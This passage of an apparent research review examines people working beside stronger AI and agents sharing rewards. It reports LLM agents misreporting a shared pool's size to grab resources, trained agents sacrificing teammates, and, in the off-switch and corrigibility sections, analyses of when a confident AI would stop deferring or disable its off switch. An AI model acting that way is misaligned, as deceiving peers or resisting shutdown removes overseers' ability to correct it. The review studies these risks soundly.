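When a person does less of the work beside a stronger AI, one of three things may be happening. Suppose a cook makes two soups per episode beside an agent that makes eight. If the cook sits down and the total falls to eight, the cook is putting in *less effort*. If the cook leaves the pots to the agent and washes dishes instead, and the total rises, that is *sensible delegation*. *Loss of skill* shows up only later, if the cook has to work alone and makes fewer soups than before. The cook's share of the soups can fall in all three cases, so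 an experiment also has to measure the total and how many soups the cook makes alone.

### Free-riding on a team's pay

The standard economic account of free-riding comes from Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If an employer can see what a team produces but not what each member contributes, a member who works less gets the full benefit of the saved effort but bears only part of the loss. Suppose an extra hour of work would earn a two-person team £30, and the member who would do it values the free time at £20. The hour is worthwhile for the team as a whole, but if the two split their earnings evenly, that member would get only £15 and so won't do the work. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole output among the members gives them all the right incentive, because each would have to receive the full value of their own extra work, and those shares would add up to more than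 the team earned.

The shared reward in multi-agent training avoids this problem because each agent gets the full 20 points for a soup. Trained agents also usually receive no penalty for effort. The lazy agents in the simulations had no such penalty to avoid, so they were not free-riding in Holmström's sense.

People can save effort by idling, so they may do so even if they receive the full reward. Suppose a person receives £100 if the task succeeds. Their partner succeeds 95 percent of the time, and they would succeed 50 percent of the time if they tried. If either can finish the task alone, the person's effort raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points and is worth £2.50. If both must succeed, the same effort is worth £47.50. Someone who would need £10 to make the effort therefore works only when both must succeed.

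### When the able slacken and when the less able do

Kerr and Bruun (1983) tested whether people try less hard when their group seems able to do without them. In one experiment, 189 undergraduates of high or low ability worked in groups of two, four or eight. Each group was scored on its best member's performance, its worst member's, or everyone's combined. Less able members tried less hard when only the best performance counted, and more able members did so when only the worst counted. A capability gap can therefore reduce either partner's effort, depending on how the task combines their work.

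Kerr also described a "sucker effect", in which people cut their own effort when a capable partner leaves the work to them. An AI agent that only maximises the score does not cut its effort for this reason, so it may be easier to free-ride on than a person.

Weaker members sometimes try harder in a group than they do alone. Psychologists call this the *Köhler effect*, after Otto Köhler, who had rowers lift a weighted bar until they were exhausted, first alone and then in pairs with a bar twice as heavy. A pair had to stop when its weaker member did, but pairs often lasted longer than that member had alone. The gain was largest when the two differed moderately in strength. If the same is true with AI partners, a much stronger AI may motivate people less than a moderately stronger one.

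Part of the effect may come from feeling needed rather than from having someone to keep up with. In *Motivation Gains on Divisible Conjunctive Group Tasks*, Larson, Bihary and Egan found that people put more effort into persisting at a demanding physical activity when it was a critical part of a two-person task than when they worked alone, even though there were no apparent differences in ability.

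### Replacing a teammate with an AI

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) replaced one member of a human team with an AI. As Kogut described the experiment to Harvard Business Review (2024), 110 two-person teams played a video game, collecting ingredients in one-minute rounds. Two teams shared each screen and had to avoid bumping into each other. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI took over from one member of some teams, and everyone played six more. The researchers paid bonuses to whole teams, so people gained from whatever the AI collected.

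Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. Only 3 percent of people did better than the AI. If everyone had kept playing as they did alone, replacing a person with the AI would have raised a pair's total from 12.8 to 13.9, or about 9 percent. Instead, teams with an AI collected 8 percent less than unchanged teams in the first round after the switch. The shortfall halved over the next four rounds and was gone by the last round.

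According to Columbia Business School, people in these teams became less productive individually and bumped into others more often. In surveys, they reported less motivation and trust, and 84 percent preferred their human teammates. Lower effort may explain some of the loss, but poor coordination probably explains some too. The recovery suggests that people were learning to play with the AI, since someone who had decided to let it do the work would have had little reason to start trying again. The comparison teams kept both members, so some of the initial drop may also come from having a new teammate, whether human or AI.

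The less skilled the human players were, the more adding an AI member hurt their team. The most skilled players' teams collected slightly more than before. The capability gap could explain this, but skilled players may also adapt better to any change. University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023) describes a game like Pong in which researchers matched the AI's skill to the human players', and human pairs still did better. An AI can evidently be a worse teammate than a person even without a capability gap.

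*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) found that people can also become more active beside a supposed AI. Three players steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, each controlling a different part of its movement. In 12 teams, the third player was "Alice", an expert human whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. In the 10 comparison teams, the third player was a person new to the task.

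Teams with Alice, an expert player who was supposedly an AI, passed through fewer rings than all-human teams, though the difference was clear only at the intermediate and hard levels. Her teammates talked less and made more control movements than people in all-human teams, although Alice made about as many movements as a human third player. The researchers suggest that people were overcompensating for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings. The experiment can't show whether her expertise or her supposed identity as an AI changed people's behaviour. Her teammates clearly didn't become passive, however, and a study that counted only control movements would have recorded their extra activity as extra effort.

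### When the AI would do better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

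| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with an AI than without one. But when the AI was stronger than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone.

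Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People would also have reached 69 percent by following the AI on a random 78 percent of reviews and using their own judgement on the rest. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In over 95 percent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

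These losses don't show that people stopped trying, because someone who accepted every answer about the hotel reviews would have scored 73 percent with no effort. The participants' own judgement lowered the result, however hard they worked at it. The most accurate division of work in this task was for the person to do nothing, as it was for the weaker cook in the narrow kitchen.

The pattern has lasted into the era of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, a set that barely overlaps the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20. The AI improved people's performance more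 when it was stronger than they were.

Human-AI combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This suggests that dividing the work is better than having both work on the same decision, but the comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Giving instructions instead of typing

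The clearest evidence of delegation comes from Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to spend 40 minutes writing advertisements for a think tank's report with either another person or an AI agent. The agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI until afterwards, although nearly everyone with an AI guessed.

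People with an AI partner made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs, but they sent 56 percent more messages, and a larger share of those messages were about the task. The AI wrote 58 percent of the text, compared with the 50 percent that each partner in a human pair must write on average. So the switch from editing to instructing was much larger than the change in who wrote the text.

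Each person with an AI submitted 50 percent more advertisements than each person in a human pair, or about 5.8 per human-AI team and 7.7 per human pair. A second person therefore added more to a team's output than the AI did. The study had no group of people working alone, so the size of the AI's contribution is unknown.

People seem to have delegated mostly sensibly. Handing over more of the writing was associated with better text, and people handed over more around the times they praised the AI's work. Participants received 9 dollars each plus a chance of winning 100 dollars for the quantity and quality of their advertisements, so they had some reason to delegate only when it helped. Human pairs produced better images, and when Ju and Aral ran a sample of the advertisements on X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. The AI teams' texts were more alike, though,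 which might matter to a client who wanted a range of ideas.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) had 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as pairs without it. They also reported more positive emotions than people working alone without AI, whereas the Super Mario players reported lower motivation. This may be because the professionals gained a helper they could direct, while the players lost a human teammate.

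### Paying people to use their own judgement

A person may accept an AI's answer even when they expect their own to be better. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. Let P_AI be the AI's chance of being right, P_H the person's chance if they solve the problem themselves, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if

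P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong answer earns nothing, and the effort of solving a problem costs a person the equivalent of 1 penny. A person who would be right 80 percent of the time expects to gain 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 pence by solving the problem. Accepting the answer of an AI that is right 70 percent of the time brings an expected 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 pence. The person therefore gains more by accepting the AI's answer, even though it is more likely to be wrong. In this model, a bonus θ for solving the problem correctly removes the distortion if θ = λ/P_H, where λ is the cost of effort and P_H is the person's chance of being right. Here that bonus is 1/0.8 = 1.25 pence.

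The researchers tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer either way. The other two groups earned 3 pence per correct answer plus a bonus. One got 3 pence more for images they solved themselves, and the other got 6 pence more for solving images on which the AI's confidence was low.

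| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. But with a bonus on every image, many people chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer, which they had already seen. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, since they also occurred without a bonus, but participants admitted to repeating the AI's answer for the money.

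The targeted bonus's effect on accuracy is doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report a significant improvement, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.18. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers each, compared with 16.3 for people without a bonus. The experiment therefore shows that pay can change how people use an AI, but not that the extra thinking was worth the time it took.

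Few experiments vary the strength of the AI and also measure human effort. An exception is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application than those with the worse one, but they also assessed applications less accurately, so their reduced effort was not sensible delegation. Harvard's summary attributes this to over-reliance.

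### Does it matter that the partner is an AI?

People may also try less hard because they feel less obligation to a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested this with 236 people, grouped in threes with one computer-controlled player. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Each token contributed returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the giver, creating the incentive to free-ride that Holmström described.

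Some groups believed the fourth player was a person and others knew it was an AI, but people's average contributions differed by less than 5 tokens between the two. What people gave depended mainly on what they and their group had given in the previous round. They saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth player had done, and that player was no more capable than they were. The result is evidence against a general tendency to free-ride on machines, though it doesn't show how people behave when a machine visibly does most of the work.

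People may feel more responsible beside an AI than beside another person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants imagined a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake over a loan, such as discriminating against an applicant, without knowing which member was at fault. When they imagined themselves in the team, they took 7 to 10 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale with an AI teammate than with a human one. When they judged someone else in that position, the difference was 9 to 14 points. The researchers favour the explanation that people see an AI as less free to choose what it does.

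This finding is some evidence against simple free-riding, because someone who expects to take the blame has a reason to check the AI's work. But the participants were dividing responsibility for an imaginary mistake that had already happened. They had no work to check, so the finding doesn't show how much effort they would have made beforehand.

Fortune (2026) reported an experiment by the consultancy BCG that measured what people did and suggests the opposite. Participants reviewed the same document, which the researchers attributed to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". People who thought an AI employee had written it found fewer errors, felt less accountable and were more likely to ask a colleague to check it. The two results may be compatible, because the person in the bank scenario was on the team that made the decision, whereas BCG's participants were checking what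 they took to be somebody else's work.

### Pay and skill

Two of these experiments clearly offered people money for a result they produced jointly with an AI. *Super Mario Meets AI* offered a team bonus, and Ju and Aral offered prizes for the advertisements, which only two of their 2,234 participants won. Holstein and colleagues paid people for their own answers, and Mutzner and colleagues let them keep whatever they didn't contribute. Few experiments have therefore directly tested whether people free-ride on a stronger AI under a shared reward, although the experiments on human groups suggest they would.

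There is even less evidence about changes in people's skills. None of the teamwork experiments took the AI away afterwards to see whether people had become worse at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the results in *AutoAnalysis* can't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students an AI chatbot for mathematics practice, then tested them without it. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice than students without one, but 17 percent lower on the later exam. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. These students were learning new material, so the lower exam scores show skill they failed to gain. An experienced worker who hands a familiar job to an AI may lose skill more slowly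 or not at all.

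## Can a stronger agent exploit a weaker one under a shared reward?

There is a simple argument that it can't. Both agents have the same return under a shared reward, so any action that raises the stronger agent's expected return by 5 points also raises the weaker agent's by 5. The stronger agent may ignore its partner or block the only pot, but it can't raise its own return while lowering its partner's. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls this situation *pure common interest*, meaning that whenever one agent's payoff rises, so do the others'. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides failures between AI agents that are meant to cooperate into miscoordination, where the agents have the same goal, and conflict, where their goals differ. By that division, agents with a shared reward can miscoordinate but can't be in conflict.

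The argument requires the agents to have identical rewards. Wanting the same thing in the everyday sense is not enough. Two cooks who both want the only promotion have opposed interests, because only one can get it.

### Where the argument stops

The argument also assumes that the reward covers everything each agent cares about. That may be fair for a program trained only on the reward, but it is a poor assumption for a person. The weaker cook might have set aside three tomatoes for supper and value them at 30 points. If the stronger cook uses them in a soup that earns each cook 20 points, the weaker cook ends up 10 points worse off. The stronger cook would use the tomatoes even for a gain of 1 point, because the reward has no term for supper.

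The same can happen to anything else the weaker agent values and the reward omits, such as its safety, its chance to learn the job or its influence over what happens. The reward protects these things only to the extent that they raise the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a general version of the problem, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but the agent's reward covers only some of them. They prove under what conditions optimising such a reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Suppose, for example, that 10 units of a resource can go either to the team's task (x) or to something only the person values (y), and that the person's utility is ln x + ln y. An even split gives a utility of 3.22. A moderately capable agent that cares only about x might secure 9 units, which lowers the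 person's utility to 2.20, while a more capable one that secures 9.99 units lowers it to −2.30. The last unit adds little to the task, but losing it hurts the person a great deal. The more capable agent does more harm here because it is better at diverting the resource.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the reward over time or by using one that refers to the full state of the world. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends their model to an agent that cares about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which optimising its version of those people's values can still end in catastrophe.

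### Teammates used as bait

Trained teams sometimes sacrifice a member to win. The best-documented cases come from StarCraft battles, where the team's reward depends on the damage it does, the enemies it kills and whether it wins, so losing a unit lowers the reward only by what that unit would have gone on to contribute.

On a map called "corridor", six identical units face 24 weaker enemies. The benchmark's designers thought the team could win only by using the narrow terrain to limit how many enemies could attack at once. *Local Advantage Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dec-POMDPs* (Avalos, Reymond and colleagues, 2021) reports that its agents learned a different strategy, in which one unit lures part of the enemy force to a remote spot and dies there. The other five defeat the enemies that come for them, recover some of their shields and then finish off the rest. The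 team won about 90 percent of its battles, while QMIX and the other methods in the comparison won almost none.

*S2RL* (2022) describes a similar tactic on the same map. One unit leaves the team to attract most of the enemies, then keeps moving to avoid attack while its teammates deal with the scattered ones.

Avalos and colleagues believe their method finds this tactic more easily because its agents share one estimate of the team's future reward, so a unit that dies early still learns from a later victory. Under QMIX and similar methods, a unit learns from its own part of the team's value, which may give it no reason to die for the others. If they are right, individual credit can protect a team member from being sacrificed, but on this map it also made the team lose nearly every battle.

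Agents don't always need to sacrifice a unit to win. On an easier map with equal forces, the method of Avalos and colleagues sometimes learned to fight normally and sometimes to use bait. It won 87 percent of its battles, while QMIX, which fought normally, won 97 percent. The reward had no term for losing a unit, so the agents had no reason to prefer the plan that kept everyone alive unless it also scored better.

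None of this shows a stronger agent sacrificing a weaker one. The six units on the corridor map are equally capable. On another map, the team has two kinds of unit and wins about 40 percent of battles with bait. The bait is a long-range unit that can draw the enemy's close-combat fighters away from their own long-range support. Its abilities suit that role, but this doesn't make it the weaker kind. A capability gap could still affect which unit dies. If a strong unit would do 10 more points of damage and a weak one 3, and both are equally good bait, sacrificing the weak one earns more shared reward. If the strong unit can distract the enemy for much longer, sacrificing it may earn more instead.

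The burden can also fall repeatedly on the same agent. *Cooperation Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a game in which three agents must escape from a dungeon, and one has to die killing a dragon to give the others the key. As training went on, one agent tended to become the regular victim. When the researchers added a rule that no agent who had died in the last two rounds should die again, the agents took turns and were about as successful as before. Taking turns does little to reduce success when the agents are interchangeable, but it would probably reduce it more if one were much better at escaping with the key.

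Whether any of these agents was exploited depends on whether it had something to lose. A StarCraft unit receives the same reward for a victory whether or not it survives, and nothing suggests that it values survival for its own sake, the way a soldier or rescue worker under the same reward would.

### Unequal power over a common pool

Agents with separate rewards can gain at each other's expense without any omission from the reward. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, placed four copies of a language model in a game with a shared pool of 120 dollars. In each of up to 12 rounds, the agents take money out, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of 120. If less than 12 dollars remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. An agent that takes z dollars receives

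z/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4

in that round. Taking 3 dollars therefore earns an agent 1 dollar and lowers everyone's share of the remainder by 0.75, so the agent gains 0.25 while the other three lose 2.25 between them. If all four received the group's total payoff instead, taking 3 dollars would lower everyone's reward by 2. The temptation comes entirely from the separate rewards.

Borah then gave one agent more power, in three steps. A "boss" moves last and sees what the others took, but may take no more than 30 dollars, the same limit as theirs. A "king" also moves last and may take everything that is left. A "misreporting king" can also announce a false figure for the size of the pool before the others choose. Here are the average changes for six models, compared with a game among equals:

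| Dominant agent | Equality of payoffs | Total payoff | Games lasting all 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | −4.1% | −32.3% | −53.3% |
| King | −11.0% | −68.4% | −76.7% |
| Misreporting king | −20.5% | −73.0% | −86.7% |

With five more models included, equality fell by 28.6 percent in the harshest condition. As a misreporting king, OpenAI's o3 took an average of 20.5 percent of what the others had left in the pool, GPT-4o took 47.9 percent and GPT-4o-mini took 95.5 percent. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

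The dominant agents took more than the others but still did badly. Among equals, each copy of GPT-4o-mini earned about 258 dollars over the game. With a misreporting king, all four copies together earned 46 dollars. If the three subordinates earned equal amounts, the equality score implies that the king received about 32 dollars, an eighth of what it would have earned as an equal. The same rough estimate puts the king below an ordinary player for all six models, though only slightly for GPT-4o. The kings took too much too soon, since leaving enough in the pool would have let them keep taking from it for 12 rounds.

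Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the models' behaviour. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable amounts correctly, and all six models usually recognised that restraint would pay more over several rounds. The labels "king" and "peasant" don't explain it either. When Borah replaced them with neutral names for two of the models, those models behaved almost the same.

The same model plays every role in the experiment, so the capability gap comes from the dominant agent's extra information and available actions, not from greater skill. Borah also didn't train the agents on their payoffs and only gave them instructions that explained the game. The results therefore show how existing models use power, not what they would learn from a reward.

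Measuring the equality of payoffs can't reveal exploitation under a shared reward, because all agents receive the same amount. A team that used one member as bait in every battle would still score as perfectly equal. Du and colleagues point out that a designer can judge a group by its total reward or by the reward of its worst-off member. Under a shared reward, these two standards always rank outcomes the same way, and neither counts a loss that the reward leaves out.

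### When equal outcomes are the wrong target

If each agent has its own reward, a designer might try to prevent exploitation by penalising unequal rewards. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) show how this can backfire when agents differ in what they can earn. In one of their games, ten agents gather apples that grow back only if some are left nearby. Five agents earn 0.5 for each apple and the other five earn 1.5. Agents can also "zap" each other, which removes the target from the game for 25 steps.

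The researchers tested two established methods that adjust each agent's reward according to how its earnings compare with the others'. With the first, low-earning agents received such heavy penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With the second, the low earners attacked the high earners.

An agent penalized for earning less than its neighbour can raise its reward by attacking that neighbour. Suppose a low earner and a high earner each gather ten apples, which give the low earner 5 points and the high earner 15, and the low earner's penalty equals the gap. The low earner then scores 5 − 10 = −5. If it zaps its neighbour, which then gathers only six apples and earns 9, the low earner scores 5 − 4 = 1. Both agents were equally restrained before the attack, but the penalty counts the high earner's natural advantage as unfairness.

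Demir and colleagues' remedy is to compare each agent with its own record. If e is an agent's recent reward, averaged so that older rewards count for less, they replace it with

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values that the agent has reached so far. Two agents that are both halfway up their own ranges then count as equal, whatever they earn per apple. The researchers also let a designer give advantaged agents a stronger incentive to be fair, and they let agents learn how others are doing from those they can see. With these changes, the low earners stopped singling out the high earners, and both groups cooperated more.

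The remedy is weak against exploitation because an agent's range depends on what it has earned, which may be much less than it could have earned. If a stronger agent has kept a weaker one from the best apples since the start, the weaker agent's highest value will be low, and a small reward may count as doing well.

In these experiments, disadvantaged agents caused part of the harm. They attacked more successful agents because the designer had rewarded equality. A plain shared reward gives no such incentive, since attacking a productive teammate lowers the attacker's own reward.

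### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also harm someone whom its reward leaves out. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a series of goals, and boxes can block their way. The researchers trained the assistant only to help the user. They then measured the bystander's empowerment, which is how much its actions influenced the state of the grid three steps later, and compared it with the bystander's empowerment beside an assistant that acted at random.

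They tested two objectives. One assistant tried to increase the user's influence over future states, while the other inferred the user's current goal and helped with that. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, with 100 layouts for each set of abilities:

| What the assistant could do | Increase the user's influence | Help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
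| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective mattered a great deal for the two more capable assistants but made no clear difference for the two weaker ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's influence, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone.

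A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm. When the assistant that tried to increase the user's influence could move any box instead of only those beside it, the rate fell from 56 to 31 percent. The researchers think this happened because the assistant had more ways to help the user and was less likely to get in the bystander's way. Sometimes an assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back and ended up standing on the goal.

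Some of the measured harm is a failure to help. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant doesn't move the box because the user never needs that corner. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander, so the trained one looks worse even though it did nothing to the bystander. The paper's definition of harm also counts any loss of influence, however small. If the reported rates use this definition, an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could show a loss in about half of the layouts by chance. The 96 percent figure is therefore much stronger evidence of harm than the figures near 50 percent.

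Yang and colleagues also tried a joint objective that added the bystander's influence to the user's. The original objective had reduced the bystander's influence in 106 layouts. The joint objective increased it in 52 percent of these and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals under the joint objective, so the original assistant had been helping the user in ways that reduced the bystander's influence.

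A weaker teammate who contributes to the score is better protected than this bystander, because freezing that teammate would lower the assistant's own reward. The protection disappears if the teammate contributes nothing or gets in the way, as the weaker cook does in the narrow kitchen.

### How much of the evidence involves a shared reward?

Very little of the evidence shows a stronger agent exploiting a weaker one under a shared reward. The StarCraft battles and the dungeon game gave agents a common goal, but the victims were not weaker than their teammates and had no known interests beyond the reward. Borah and Demir and colleagues studied agents with separate rewards. In Yang and colleagues' study, the assistant's reward did not account for the bystander. The closest case with a real person is the *Honor of Kings* agent that competed with its human teammate for a monster, but that agent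 also received small rewards for gold and kills.

The case that a stronger agent can exploit a weaker one under a truly shared reward therefore rests mainly on theory. The theory is sound within its limits, because an agent has no reason to avoid harming anything its reward leaves out. But none of these experiments measures how often a capability gap would lead to such harm.

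## What follows when a strong AI and weaker humans share an objective?

Even a much stronger AI needs a person if that person alone knows the objective. It needs them less as it learns the objective, and once it judges better than they do, waiting for their approval lowers their shared reward. The person can still lose something they value, such as taking part in the work, if the objective omits it.

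### The assistance game

The strong cook could exploit the weak one because the reward left out the tomatoes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a model in which the reward is whatever the person values. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. A human and a robot both receive

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates these by watching what the human does. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, with no extra reward for either.

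In one of their examples, the pair makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one item of each kind is worth 1.00. But if the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is therefore better overall, because it loses 0.02 on the human's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

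Averaged over all values of θ, the human's two items are worth about 1.5, and what the robot learns from them raises the value of its output from 50 to about 67.8. The human therefore contributes about 12 times as much by showing the robot what to make as by making things. If the robot already knew θ, it would gain nothing from watching, and the human would add only the two items.

These figures assume that the human and the robot have agreed in advance how to read each other's actions, but a real person and a new assistant have not. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally and presented a much faster way to solve such games. In the paper's larger games, the human still taught, and the robot achieved more for the human by treating the human's actions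 as teaching.

### When should a strong AI defer?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a single decision in which a robot can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that is. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for the human.

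People make mistakes, however. Suppose the AI believes that an action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the human misjudges it with probability e in either case. Acting at once earns 2p − 1 on average. If the AI defers, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, which earns

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

If p is above 0.5, acting is better than switching off, so the AI should defer when

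p − e > 2p − 1, and so e < 1 − p

| AI's confidence that the action is good (p) | Reward from acting | Reward from deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time | Human error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1% |

The AI's chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so it gains from deferring to a person only if that person is wrong less often. As the AI improves, it may therefore stop deferring to someone whose judgement hasn't changed.

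High stakes extend the range in which deferring is better. If a bad action costs L instead of 1, the condition becomes

e / (1 − e) < L(1 − p) / p

With p = 0.95 and L = 10, the AI should defer to a human who errs up to 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when L = 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring. But they accept that some people shouldn't have the final say, and they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child an off switch.

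### Does an AI that has learned enough stop deferring?

An obvious objection is that this incentive disappears as the AI learns. In the simple version above, that can happen very quickly. Suppose p is 0.7, the human errs 10 percent of the time, and the human approves the action. The AI's confidence rises to

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95

If exactly the same decision comes up again, the AI does better by not asking. One approval is enough whenever p is above 0.5 and the human sometimes errs, because a refusal the second time would cancel the approval and return the AI to its original p, which still favours acting.

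A person may need to stop an AI even when it has learned what they want and is trying to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person may know something about the world that the AI doesn't, and may recognise that a plan would be disastrous. The AI then has a reason to defer even if it knows the person's values perfectly.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises the more serious possibility that the AI is confident but wrong. If its initial beliefs or its model of what people can want are faulty, more evidence may not lead it to the truth, and it may ignore a command to shut down. Suppose an AI is 95 percent sure of its actions but right only 60 percent of the time. It acts, expecting a reward of 0.90, and gets 0.20 on average. Deferring to the human who errs 10 percent of the time would have yielded 0.50. An off switch is most valuable in this situation, but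 the AI calculates that it will do better by ignoring the switch.

Designers could try to keep the AI uncertain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that without this uncertainty, the AI will disable its off switch if the human is not fully rational. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI that is less sure than its evidence warrants is also less useful. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from, so it may be largest for the most capable systems.

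People also change their minds, which gives an AI a continuing reason to check with them. The assistance game leaves this reason out because it treats θ as fixed. But an AI that could predict such changes well would have less reason to ask.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down on request under certain conditions, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests a shutdown when carrying on would be better. The second condition rules out anyone who sometimes requests one by mistake. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) criticises the assistance-game approach because it assumes an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which is an unsolved problem. The paper proposes changing an AI's goal, whatever it is, so that the AI accepts updates to it. If this works, it would suit a large capability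 gap better, because the AI's deference would not depend on the human being the better judge.

### A strong builder that doesn't know the plan

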